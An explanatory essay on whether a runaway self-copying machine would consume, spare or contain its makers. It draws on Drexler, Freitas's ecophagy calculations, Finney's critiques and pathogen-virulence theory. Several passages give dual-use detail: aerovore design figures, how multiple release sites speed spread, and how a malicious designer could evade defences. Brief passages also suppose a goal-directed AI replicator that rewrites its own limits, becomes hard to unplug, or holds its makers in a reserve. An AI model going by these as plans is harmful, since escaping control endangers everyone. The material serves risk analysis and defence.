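# Would a runaway replicator destroy its creators, spare them or contain them?

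## What a runaway replicator is and what could become of its makers

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself from the materials and energy around it. Bacteria copy themselves using nutrients, and computer worms copy themselves using other people's machines. Engineers have proposed factories that would build copies of themselves from lunar soil. In the "grey goo" scenario, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler described in 1986, microscopic machines turn the living world into more of themselves. A runaway replicator is one whose makers can no longer stop or steer its spread. "Makers" here means the whole species or civilisation that built it, not only the laboratory responsible.

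Writers were discussing machines that reproduce and evolve within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), according to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the idea. Samuel Butler, the most important of them, feared that machines would displace us, though he also imagined gentler endings. In the best-known ending, everything turns into copies of the replicator. Whether a runaway replicator has to end that way depends on what it needs in order to copy itself, what makes it stop, and whether it has any purpose besides copying.

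### What a replicator needs

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator broadly, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", a definition that Freitas and Merkle (2004) repeat in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It includes a printed page, because people photocopy pages. The narrower sense excludes the page, because the photocopier does all the copying. This distinction is not completely sharp, however. *Self-Reproducing Machines* points out that no system copies itself unaided, because copying always requires a suitable structure in a suitable environment.

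The structure has to supply or find instructions for what to build, a builder to carry them out, materials, and energy. The instructions raise a puzzle because, if a machine contains a full description of itself, that description should include a description of the description, and so on without end.

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, had solved this by 1948. *From Idea to Reality* describes his machine as a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape of coded instructions. The building unit reads the tape and assembles whatever machine it describes. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The control unit runs the builder, then the copier, puts the new tape into the new machine and releases it. If the tape describes a builder, a copier and a control unit, the result is a second machine just like the first, with the same tape inside.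 This avoids an endless regress because the tape describes only the machinery and does not have to describe itself. The tape can also describe a device that has nothing to do with copying, which every descendant will then carry. A copying error in that stretch of tape can change what the offspring do while leaving them able to reproduce, so the machines can evolve. Von Neumann ignored fuel, though, and in the one model he worked out in detail (a grid in which a single machine and its tape fill about 200,000 squares), new parts appear out of nothing.

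*The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of the same history, says a real machine needs both *production closure*, the ability to build every one of its own parts, and *material closure*, the ability to gather all the raw materials from its surroundings. It also has to power itself, make repairs and clear away waste before the buildup stops it from working. Bacteria can do all this in the open, but no machine today can, as Nanowerk's *Gray Goo* notes.

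A replicator can be much simpler if its environment does part of the job, but then it works in fewer places. A biological virus has almost no machinery of its own and copies itself only inside living cells, and a computer worm needs computers. Saying that something "copies itself" is therefore incomplete without saying where it can do so, because how far the copying can go depends largely on those surroundings.

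### What makes it a runaway

A replicator is "runaway", in the sense that matters for its makers' fate, when nobody can control it. A machine that doubles only once a century has run away if nobody can bring it back under control. Speed alone is not enough, since bacteria in a sealed flask may double every half hour and remain entirely under the control of whoever holds the flask. People often use "runaway" for fast growth, however. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, for instance, describes a study by the engineer Alex Ellery of "runaway population growth" among self-copying space probes.

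Designers can try to keep control of a replicator by making it depend on something they can withhold. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a "broadcast architecture", in which the instructions are stored outside the machines and transmitted to them, and a "vitamin architecture", in which the machines need a material that they can't find or make. Cutting off the signal or the material stops the copying. Freitas and Merkle thought the law should forbid any physical replicator that is not inherently safe.

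The abilities that make a replicator useful may also make it harder to control. A NASA study group that considered self-copying lunar factories in 1980 argued, in a report quoted in *More Recent Developments*, that a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably also need some ability to reprogram itself. Such a machine may rewrite the instructions that kept it in check.

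Control also comes in degrees. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists six kinds of property that make a system hard to switch off, each of which a system can have to some degree or not at all. A replicator might be stoppable in principle, but only through sacrifices nobody will make. It is simplest to consider the makers' fate in the hard case, in which they have tried everything they can to stop the replicator and failed.

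### How it grows

Suppose a replicator takes one hour to build a copy, the copy starts work at once, and no machine ever breaks or stops. One machine becomes two after an hour, four after two hours, eight after three. In general

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number of machines at the start, N(t) the number at time t, and T the replication time, which in this example is one hour. A single machine has become 1,024 after ten hours, nearly 17 million after a day and about 281 trillion after two days.

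The number of machines depends more than one might think on the assumption that none of them ever stops building copies. If each machine builds one copy and then retires, there are 25 machines after a day. Freitas and Merkle describe a less drastic case in which each machine builds two copies per cycle. After two cycles there are nine machines if all of them keep going, and seven if each retires after its first pair.

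They also list what exponential growth requires: plentiful materials, energy and information, somewhere to put the waste, room to spread, and freedom from excessive mortality, predators and other outside checks. If any of these is missing, growth may become slower than exponential or stop. People tend to forget the need for room. If six-sided machines on a flat plain build each copy right beside themselves and never move, then after five generations the machines in the middle have neighbours on every side, and from then on only those at the edge can copy. The population then grows roughly with the square of time. In open space, growth follows the cube of time instead, because a swarm can't expand faster than its members travel.

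When materials run short, ecologists replace the doubling law with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = R · N · (1 − N/K)

The left side is the speed at which the population grows. R is the growth rate the population would have with no shortage, and K is the *carrying capacity*, the largest population the surroundings can support. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is exponential. As N gets close to K, the bracket and the growth both shrink towards zero. A plot of N against time is an S-shaped curve.

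If the earlier machine, which needs an hour per copy, has a fixed stock of material, enough for a million machines, then K is one million and R is about 0.69 per hour (the natural logarithm of 2, for one doubling an hour). The equation then has the solution N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−t)), with t in hours.

| Hours | Machines, unlimited material | Machines, stock for one million |
|---|---|---|
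| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 512,000 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | about 944,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 999,000 |

The two columns are almost identical for the first ten hours, so anyone watching the early growth could not tell from the numbers whether a limit was coming, or where. A stock a million times larger would delay the levelling off by only about twenty hours.

The equation doesn't specify what the stock consists of. If it is a heap of scrap metal, the makers lose only the scrap by the time growth ends. Growth would follow the same kind of curve if the stock were all the carbon in living things, but the replicator would then use up its makers along with everything else alive. The fact that growth must stop somewhere therefore doesn't by itself make the makers safe. It has to stop before the replicator reaches them or anything they can't live without.

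### With and without goals

A *mindless replicator* follows a fixed copying routine and represents no goals. Examples are bacteria, ordinary computer worms and the nanomachines of grey goo. A *goal-directed replicator* chooses its actions, including copying, to achieve some aim. A self-copying AI system could be one, as could an interstellar probe carrying such a system. The aim need not be noble or even sensible, and the replicator need not be conscious.

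Once a mindless replicator has run away, only its surroundings can stop it. It may run out of something it needs, poison itself with its own waste, or meet something that destroys it faster than it can copy itself. Engineers can build in a counter, as in the 1980 designs Freitas and Merkle describe, where each machine makes a fixed number of copies and then turns to other work. But a replicator with a working counter has not run away, because its makers still control its copying. If the counter fails, only the surroundings can limit it. What happens to the makers of a mindless replicator therefore depends on physics and ecology: what it can consume, how fast, and what gets in its way.

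A goal-directed replicator faces the same physical limits as a mindless one, but it may also choose to stop. Each copy uses material and energy that it could put toward its aim, so at some point it may have no reason to make another. It may also have some reason to leave a particular place, or particular beings, alone. This doesn't make it safer in general, because if it lacked some element it might look for it elsewhere or redesign itself to do without, where a mindless replicator would halt. Since it can choose, it could treat its makers better or worse than a mindless replicator would. Predicting which requires knowing its goals and how useful its makers would be to it, alive or dead.

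A replicator that starts out mindless could also become the other kind over time. *The Next Evolution* describes natural selection as the process by which organisms came to act on rules of their own, while simpler matter is moved only by physical law. Given enough time, copying errors and selection might lead machines to do the same.

### What could become of the makers

There are five possible fates for the makers. In the first, the replicator may *consume* them, using their bodies as raw material. In the second, it may *kill them as a side effect* by using up or ruining something they depend on. *The Next Evolution* warns that even very simple physical replicators, if they evolved quickly, could starve our ecosystem of matter, energy and living space. The makers die either way, but different evidence bears on each fate, because the first depends on whether human bodies are useful to the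 replicator and the second on how much of the planet it takes.

The makers may instead *coexist* with it, because physical limits hold it back, or because it is indifferent to them and its activity happens to leave enough of their world intact. It may *spare* them, leaving them alive and free even though this sets back its other aims, if only slightly. Or it may *contain* them, keeping them alive within limits that it sets, as in a reserve, a zoo or a simulated world. Only a goal-directed replicator can spare or contain them on purpose, because only that kind can have reasons for what it does.

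Early writers imagined some of these outcomes. Butler suggested that machines might make us their servants but still look after us well, at least while they relied on us for upkeep. This comes close to containment. John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* describes an unusually considerate form of sparing. People come to worship the machine that provides for them, and it leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently again.

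| Outcome | Do the makers survive? | Do they direct their own future? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed | No | No |
| Killed as a side effect | No | No |
| Coexistence | Yes | As far as the replicator's spread leaves them room |
| Spared | Yes | Largely, but they can't undo the replicator |
| Contained | Yes | Only within limits that the replicator sets |

The last column shows how much control the makers keep over themselves, because they could survive and still lose it. In every row they have already lost control of the replicator, which is what "runaway" means. Someone who cares only that humanity survives will count the bottom three rows as good news, but someone who cares about humanity running its own affairs may find the bottom row hardly better than the top one.

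One outcome can also follow another. In the worked example, the replicator had used about a thousandth of its stock after ten hours, and until then an observer would have called the situation coexistence. A replicator might keep its makers in a reserve for a thousand years and then find another use for the land. Any claim that the makers survive should therefore include a date or a reason to think the arrangement would last.

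### What "necessarily" demands

The claim that a runaway replicator would *necessarily* destroy its makers means that there is no physically possible case in which one gets loose and the makers live. A single counterexample refutes it, as long as the replicator is beyond its makers' control, the case respects physics, and the makers survive because of the replicator's nature and surroundings, not because of an added assumption that it stopped in time. Likewise, one coherent case of destruction refutes the claim that a runaway replicator would necessarily leave its makers alive.

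Someone who expects destruction can narrow the claim to runaway replicators that can feed on all the matter their makers depend on and that never stop while any is left. Those would surely kill their makers, but this is close to true by definition. The disagreement then moves to whether real replicators would be like that. A merely possible case of survival can't settle that question, because someone could accept the case and still believe that 999 runaway replicators in a thousand would leave nobody alive.

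Counting possible designs won't provide the missing odds either. Freitas and Merkle identify 137 properties in which physical replicators can differ, and estimate that these produce more than 10⁷⁰ distinct classes of machine. Even proof that most of those classes were harmless to their makers would be little help in judging the danger, because engineers don't pick designs at random, and the replicators that escape control are unlikely to be a representative sample of those that engineers build.

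## The case that mindless replicators would consume everything, and the physical limits

The classic argument that a mindless replicator would consume the living world comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that build things molecule by molecule. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Drexler calculates how long such a machine would take to copy itself. He estimates that its parts would contain under 150 million atoms, but assumes a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms a second, a copy takes 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions. In ten hours, one machine working alone would build 36 copies, but because the copies also build copies, the population would double 36 times, to about 69 billion.

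Drexler imagined this machine floating in a bottle of chemicals, where it could do no more than use them up. Grey goo needs a machine that can feed in the open. To argue that one was possible, Drexler compared such machines with living things, in a passage that Freitas (2000) quotes at length in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Drexler wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants, leaving vegetation that nothing could eat. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could digest almost anything might blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

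The strongest version of the argument rests on few assumptions. Bacteria already copy themselves in the open, so no law of physics forbids it. Evolution had to work with proteins and modify what already existed, so an engineer with better materials might well outdo it. The machine would need no malice or intelligence, only an advantage over existing life in gathering carbon and energy, and the animals and microbes that keep ordinary organisms in check would have had no chance to adapt to it. Exponential growth would then allow it to consume everything. The weakest step is probably the assumption that a single tiny machine could be tough, omnivorous and quick to copy itself, since no bacterium is all three. Drexler also wrote that such replicators could be too hard to stop "at least if we make no preparation", a condition that people often omit when they retell the story.

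Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much wider public in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. His main concern was destructive self-replication, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). A bomb does its damage once, whereas something that copies itself can do harm far greater than the act of releasing it, and whoever released it may have meant well. Joy therefore cared less than Drexler had about laboratory accidents in particular, because a nation, a company or one person could start the same process on purpose.

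### Two hours on paper

Drexler gave his figure of "days" without a detailed calculation. Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, attempted one the month Joy's essay appeared. He used the word "ecophagy" for replicators consuming an ecosystem.

He first considered what the machines would feed on. Designers of nanomachines favoured diamond-like materials, which require a lot of carbon. Carbon makes up about 23% of living things by weight but only about 0.03% of the Earth's crust, and rock also holds hardly any usable energy. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of crust supplies less than a millionth of a watt, whereas a cubic metre of working nanomachines would need at least 100,000 watts. Machines of this kind therefore could not turn the whole planet into copies of themselves, as they do in the more lurid versions of the story. But living matter supplies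 both carbon and energy, so the machines would still threaten their makers, who are made of living matter and depend on it for food.

Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5×10¹⁵ kilograms. Replicators made with all their carbon would weigh about 1.2×10¹⁵ kilograms. He estimated that the smallest workable machine, with two molecular arms and a simple computer, would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. It could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds. Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut this to one second, but Freitas thought that was probably unachievable because they would run too hot and make too many mistakes.

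To get from one machine to the final mass, he used

M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/T)

This is the earlier doubling law, with mass in place of the number of machines and e (about 2.718) in place of 2. Freitas assumed that every part of a new machine starts work as soon as it exists, so the population grows by a factor of e in each replication time. The final mass is about 7×10³² times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so the process takes about 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts building, the same growth takes 109 doublings, or about three hours.

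Both figures are based on the assumptions that every machine always has food within reach, has every element it needs and can shed its heat. Freitas then dropped these assumptions.

### Distance and scarce elements

Microscopic machines in the air can travel only about as fast as the wind, which averages roughly 10 metres a second. Freitas calculated that machines released from a single site would need about 30 days to cover the Earth, however quickly they copied themselves. This limit would slow the spread from an accident in one laboratory, but it matters much less if someone deliberately scatters the first machines, because the time falls with the square root of the number of release sites. A hundred evenly spaced sites would cut it to three days, and a million would cut it to 40 minutes.

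Scarce elements slow copying, much as a shortage of iron limits the growth of plankton in the open ocean. The designs that Freitas examined used eight elements, and sulphur was the hardest to find enough of. It made up 3.65% to 7.98% of the machines but only about 0.2% of the human body, so a machine feeding on flesh would have to process 19 to 41 times its own weight to collect enough. If every copy took 41 times as long, the two hours would become about three and a half days. But an engineer can design machines that need less sulphur, and Freitas expected sensible design to remove most such shortages.

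### Waste heat

Heat is harder to design away. Every machine gives off heat as it breaks and remakes chemical bonds, and the Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space. At a steady temperature, the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

P(sun) + P(waste) = 4πR² · ε · σ · θ⁴

The left side adds the sunlight the surface absorbs, about 1.75×10¹⁷ watts, to the replicators' waste heat. On the right, 4πR² is the area of the Earth, ε (here 0.97) measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and θ is the temperature in kelvins. With no replicators, the equation gives 281 kelvins, or 8°C, which is cooler than the real Earth because Freitas left out the greenhouse effect. The equation also gives the amount of waste heat that would produce any higher temperature. For a rise of 4°C, it is about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a thousand times the power humanity was generating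 when he wrote.

Replicators would use up such an allowance early in their growth. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules of heat. A kilogram of machines that builds another kilogram every 100 seconds would therefore give off a million watts. If the temperature may rise by 19°C, to 300 kelvins, the allowance is about 5×10¹⁶ watts, which 5×10¹⁰ kilograms of machines would use up. That is 0.001% of the mass of living things, and unhindered growth from one machine would reach it in less than two hours.

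From then on, staying under the ceiling means adding the same mass every second. It takes twice as long to double a population of two million tonnes as a population of one million tonnes, so each doubling lasts twice as long as the one before. Freitas counted about 17 doublings still to go at this point and gave them seven months altogether, most of it spent on the last two. His calculations for the final doubling come out as follows, with the durations converted from seconds:

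| Warming above the starting point | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | about 20 months | about 2 months | about 14 hours |
| 19°C | about 4 months | about 12 days | about 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | about 12 days | about 28 hours | about 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known conclusion, that ecophagy would take about 20 months if it added no more than about 4°C to global warming, comes from the top left entry. He chose 4°C because he thought climatologists would immediately notice that much warming.

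The 20-month estimate is rough and probably too long. It covers only the final doubling, though the earlier ones together would take about as long again. More importantly, it implies that the final doubling releases about 5×10²³ joules, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. Only 1.2×10¹⁵ kilograms would become machinery, and building that much at 100 megajoules a kilogram would release 1.2×10²³ joules. This is close to Freitas's own estimate that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules. With the smaller amount of heat, the whole process would take four or five months at 4°C of warming, and about four weeks at 19°C. His method still shows that machines like these couldn't finish in an afternoon without overheating the living matter they consume, but it doesn't reliably show that they would need 20 months.

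### What the delay is worth

Physics does not require a replicator to stay under 4°C or 19°C, so a mindless one would do so only if somebody had built in a temperature limit. Otherwise it would keep copying itself until heat interfered. Freitas suggested that this might happen around the boiling point of water, when the machines could no longer use chemistry that depends on liquid water. Heat can therefore stop a replicator before it uses all the biosphere's carbon, but everyone, including its makers, would have died long before then.

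Freitas argued that heat and distance would give people time to notice runaway replicators and fight back, and he did not claim that the replicators would consume everything. He recommended using infrared satellites to watch the Earth's surface for hot spots, starting research on defences, and banning experiments with free-living artificial replicators. He also thought the defenders would have the advantage because they could build their own machines beforehand, those machines would not have to copy themselves, and destroying a complicated device generally takes fewer resources than building one.

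In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an online mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) praised Freitas's numbers but disputed nearly all the conclusions Freitas had drawn from them. He found the 20-month case absurd because it imagines replicators consuming the entire biosphere at a pace meant to escape notice, when people would notice the loss of New York without measuring the temperature. He also objected to the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had offered it for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy, and Freitas himself reported that green plants use only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules, the process would take about three weeks instead of seven months. Finney also said that an optimal design might finish within minutes, or even in 76 seconds, but this went too far. The 76-second figure comes from a calculation that ignores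 heat and uses the one-second replication time that Freitas had rejected. Even at 0.1 megajoules, the final doubling must take about 17 minutes to avoid boiling the oceans.

Finney's best point was that detecting replicators doesn't stop them. To guard all plants, animals and fungi, Freitas had proposed about 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would visit each of their cells about once a year. Finney observed that building this would take some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the replicators in the same paper use energy less efficiently than grass. The attackers might well arrive decades before the defence. Joy also disliked the idea of a shield, calling it "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it" (quoted in Freitas 2006, in *Molecular Manufacturing*). Freitas replied that a ban on the research would fail, and would hold back responsible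 groups more than reckless ones, leaving the world with the weapon and no defence. By 2003 Joy had come to want to give "the good guys a head start".

This dispute is about whether people could stop the replicators before they ran away. If the makers act too slowly or their defences fail, most of Freitas's limits affect only how soon the makers die.

Living things can replace some of what a slow replicator removes, because forests and oceans take up carbon and plants may grow faster when there is more carbon dioxide in the air. Freitas estimated that the biosphere could regrow between 2×10¹³ and 5×10¹⁴ kilograms a year, or about 0.4% to 10% of its mass. Replicators that consumed less than this might never outpace regrowth, and their makers could live alongside them without intervening.

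But a growing population of replicators that starts below a threshold will stay there only if something limits it, such as a shortage of some element or a steady rate of breakdown. Regrowth also needs carbon, and machines made of diamond would not rot and release it. At the low end of Freitas's range, the machines would lock up as much carbon in about a century as the atmosphere contained in 2000. The oceans hold far more and would release some of it, so a carbon shortage could be a long way off.

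### Machines with other diets

Freitas thought the highest near-term risk came from a replicator far simpler than one that can digest any living thing. It would feed on a single uniform, energy-rich material and spread along with it. His example was a replicator that consumes tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt. The world's roads hold about 3×10¹³ kilograms of asphalt, and cars and aircraft would carry the machines from one stretch to the next. Losing every road and tyre would be a disaster, and some people would die when deliveries of food and medicine failed, but the machines would stop when they ran out of asphalt. A replicator of this kind could be completely beyond human control and still leave most of humanity alive, so a runaway replicator would not necessarily destroy its makers.

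A different diet can also make replicators more dangerous. Freitas estimated that the methane beneath the seabed and the carbon dioxide dissolved in the oceans contain well over ten times as much carbon as all living things. Replicators feeding there, which he called "gray plankton", could multiply for a long time without consuming any plants or animals, and then come ashore in enormous numbers. He calculated that their heat would be detectable once there were about 20,000 tonnes of them, if somebody were measuring deep-ocean temperatures closely enough.

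In Freitas's most alarming case, the replicators need only air and sunlight. These "aerovores", a word he credits to J. Storrs Hall, are floating machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. They would take carbon from carbon dioxide and hydrogen from water vapour. Ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, so each machine would need a shield, and most of its bulk would be graphite around a tiny working core. Freitas estimated a radius of about 275 nanometres, less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and a replication time of about 46 minutes.

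The descendants of one such machine would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and practically all of it after 2.0 days, leaving three and a half hours between the first sign of dimming and darkness. Freitas's calculation ignores the time that wind takes to spread the machines, so a real outbreak would need many release sites to spread this fast. Dust monitors might give an earlier warning if engineers could make them distinguish replicators from ordinary dust. The machines would weigh little more per cubic metre of air than the dust normally found over an industrial city. If monitors could detect them at a hundred-millionth of the final amount, the warning would come about 14 hours before darkness, by the same growth formula.

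Aerovores have a natural limit, which Freitas named the "opacity brake". Once they have covered the sky, each new machine shades an older one, so the population can grow only at a constant rate. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere. But this limit takes effect only after they have blocked the sunlight, so crops would fail and people would starve, even though the machines would not need human bodies as material.

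Freitas proposed catching the aerovores with nets. A million launch sites would each send up 88 kilograms of defensive machines, which would not copy themselves. Each machine would carry a piece of mesh with holes too small for an aerovore to pass through, and together they would sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. That is longer than three and a half hours, but a few days of darkness would not kill everybody, and the nets could catch up once the replicators' growth had stopped accelerating. In a second message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Finney objected that the defenders would also have to clear the ground and the lungs of every animal, and would have to start again if they missed any aerovores. He took more comfort from the chemistry, because most of the larger designs that engineers had proposed needed other elements too. Freitas agreed that a machine without them would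 be very difficult to build, though he thought it possible in theory. Humanity's safety from aerovores may therefore depend on the unsettled question of whether four elements are enough to make one.

### Factories that stay on the desk

Drexler came to regret how well the scenario had caught on. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, the director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Institute of Physics announced in a press release headlined *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). The paper's argument was more modest than the headline suggests. As Drexler (2004) summarized it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, systems that don't copy themselves can do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently, so nobody has an incentive to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator would require.

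Drexler and Phoenix proposed a desktop factory in place of a swarm. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, had already described such a machine in detail. A great many tiny fabricators inside it make small parts, which other machinery joins into larger and larger blocks until the product is finished. Phoenix argued that the factory should be able to make another factory like itself. That would make it a replicator in the broad sense, and such factories could multiply exponentially for as long as people kept them supplied. But the factory can't move or gather its own supplies, and a fabricator removed from it is inert.

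In a passage that Freitas reproduces, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed what a free-living replicator would need besides a fabricator. It would need a way to travel, a shell to keep out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals, a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them, and a way to break down whatever it came across into usable ingredients. All this would have to fit into one tiny package with the fabricator. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident. "Absolutely" is too strong for an argument about engineering difficulty and incentives. Freitas had said in 2000 only that an accident was highly unlikely, and he made an exception for people who deliberately try to evolve artificial life in hardware.

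Drexler and the Center both left open the possibility that someone could build grey goo on purpose. Drexler wrote that the laws of physics do not forbid runaway replication, and he and Phoenix wanted a legal ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-copying nanomachine. The Center thought grey goo would have almost no military or commercial value but might be useful for blackmail. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, since plenty of people write computer viruses for no profit. Drexler saw a greater danger in what states and companies would choose to do with the technology, and he and Phoenix expected weapons that don't copy themselves to be easier to build and more attractive to investors.

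The 2004 argument gives good reason to think that a grey goo replicator will probably never exist, but it does little to show that people would survive one. If somebody built an omnivorous replicator and lost control of it, safer factories elsewhere would not slow it down. As of 2026 the question remains hypothetical. Molecular technology has kept improving, but in quite different directions from those Drexler laid out in 1986. The closest things to a dangerous free-living replicator that anyone might soon build are biological, such as mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life.

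### Whether grey goo would need intelligence

Some people argue that no mindless machine could ever become grey goo. To consume the whole living world, it would have to find materials in forests, deserts, cities and seas, work out what they contained, process them, and adapt when something ran short. Meanwhile, people would be burning it, poisoning it and perhaps sending replicators of their own against it. On this view, a replicator could beat a society that defends its resources only by outthinking it. Grey goo would then be a less plausible form of the danger from hostile artificial intelligence, and whatever keeps AI systems under control would deal with it too.

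This argument is persuasive for a machine that has to consume everything, but an aerovore needs only air and light. Carbon dioxide and water vapour are much the same over land and sea, so it has few decisions to make. A replicator's designer can also plan in advance how it will get past defences. An ordinary computer worm works this way, repeating on every machine it reaches a trick that its author devised after studying the defences. A malicious engineer could likewise design replicators that hide in small numbers in many places or that spread widely before doing any harm.

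Intelligence would matter most to replicators in a long contest, where defenders have the means to fight and change their methods, and a fixed routine can't adapt. Against unprepared people, aerovores whose numbers double about every 32 minutes may need no intelligence, because people would have so little time to invent a response. Given long enough, copying errors and natural selection might produce the intelligence that the designer left out, though engineers can make that very unlikely by having each machine check its instructions and shut down if it finds a mistake. An engineer who wanted to do harm would also have a reason to include this check, since most random errors would only break the weapon.

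## The case that replicators come to coexist with what they feed on

Natural selection might make a replicator milder as well as more cunning. A parasite that kills its host within a day has only a day to reach another, so a variant that kills more slowly may leave more descendants and take over. Even a parasite that never changes may run short of hosts before it finds the last of them. On this view, a replicator that lived off its makers would lose its means of spreading if it destroyed them, so some of each will usually survive. Supporters can point out that microbes have been copying themselves for billions of years without consuming everything else alive.

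According to *Death is overrated*, a paper on the evolution of virulence, biologists used to believe that pathogens would eventually become harmless, since a pathogen that kills its host cuts short its own infection. The epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May changed this view around 1980, when they tried to explain both why pathogens harm their hosts at all and why they don't harm them more. Their answer still allows host and pathogen to coexist, but the host fares much worse than under the older view.

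### How much harm spreads best

Anderson and May measured a pathogen's success by the number of new infections that each infection causes:

R₀ = β / (μ + α + γ)

R₀ is the average number of hosts that one infected host goes on to infect when all the others are still susceptible. The transmission rate, β, is the number of new infections an infected host causes per day. It depends on how often that host meets others and the chance that a meeting passes on the infection. Some versions of the formula, such as the one in the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, multiply β by the density of susceptible hosts, but here that density is fixed and included in β. The denominator is the sum of the rates at which infected hosts die of other causes (μ), die of the infection (α) and recover (γ). If these add up to 0.05 per day, the average infection lasts 1/0.05, or 20 days. A pathogen can persist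 only if R₀ is greater than 1.

The rate α measures virulence. A pathogen has to multiply inside its host to spread, and the review *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* explains that this multiplication inevitably does some damage. A strain that multiplies more therefore tends to have both a higher β and a higher α, which is called the virulence trade-off. If a pathogen could lower α without changing anything else, R₀ would rise, and the old belief that pathogens eventually become harmless would be right.

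Suppose, for example, that β is the square root of α, so a strain must kill four times as fast to transmit twice as fast. Let μ be 0.01 per day and γ be 0.03 per day.

| Killing rate α (per day) | Average infection | Share of infected hosts killed | R₀ | Doubling time at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 days | 20% | 2.0 | 14 days |
| 0.04 | 12.5 days | 50% | 2.5 | 5.8 days |
| 0.16 | 5 days | 80% | 2.0 | 3.5 days |
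| 0.25 | 3.4 days | 86% | 1.7 | 3.3 days |
| 1.00 | about 1 day | 96% | 0.96 | it dies out |

The strain in the second row has the highest R₀, and in this simple model it eventually displaces the others. With an R₀ of 2.5, it can persist when only 40% of hosts are susceptible. At that level, each case of a strain with an R₀ of 2.0 causes only 0.8 new cases, so that strain disappears. The surviving strain has intermediate virulence, but it still kills half of the hosts it infects, so the theory gives reason to expect only that some hosts will survive.

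The result also depends heavily on the square root. If β were five times α instead, R₀ would be 2.5 at a killing rate of 0.04, 4.0 at 0.16 and 4.8 at 1.00, and the deadliest strain would win. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains that, in general, pathogens evolve towards intermediate virulence when the gains in transmission level off, and towards maximum virulence when transmission rises linearly with virulence. Modellers usually assume that the gains level off, but according to *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*, few studies have tested that assumption.

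The last column of the table gives reason to doubt that a new replicator will quickly become mild. While almost every host is susceptible, the strain that kills 86% of its hosts spreads faster than the one that kills half, because a short infection matters less when there are plenty of new hosts to reach. The milder strain spreads faster only after susceptible hosts become scarce, and by then a great many hosts may be dead.

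A pathogen can also leave survivors without evolving. As hosts die or become immune, each infected host passes the pathogen to fewer others, and the outbreak fades before it reaches everyone. In the simplest model, where the population mixes freely and nobody is born during the outbreak, a disease with an R₀ of 2.5 infects about 89% of hosts, so about one in nine would survive even if every infection were fatal. With an R₀ of 10, only about one in 22,000 would escape infection.

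### Australia's rabbits

The best evidence for the trade-off comes from Australia, which tried to wipe out its wild European rabbits, a pest, by releasing the myxoma virus among them in 1950. The virus causes a mostly harmless lump on the skin in its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti. European rabbits had never encountered it, and it killed nearly all of them. Over the next five years it spread across their entire Australian range.

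Frank Fenner, an Australian virologist, and his colleagues collected virus from the field over the following decades and tested how lethal it was in laboratory rabbits. These rabbits had not been through the epidemic, so a change in their death rate pointed to a change in the virus. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that the strain first released killed an estimated 99.8% of infected rabbits. Within two years, slightly weaker strains that killed 90–99% had become dominant, even though people were still releasing the original. A later account, *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, gives a death rate of 60–95% for the variants that came to dominate in the field.

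Mosquitoes carry the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a rabbit that took longer to die could pass it to more mosquitoes. The weakest strains also spread less, because the rabbits' immune systems controlled them, according to the review *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. In the formula, a very weak strain has a low α but a high γ, because rabbits recover from it sooner. Much the same happened in Europe after someone released a separate strain in France, so the Australian result is unlikely to have been luck.

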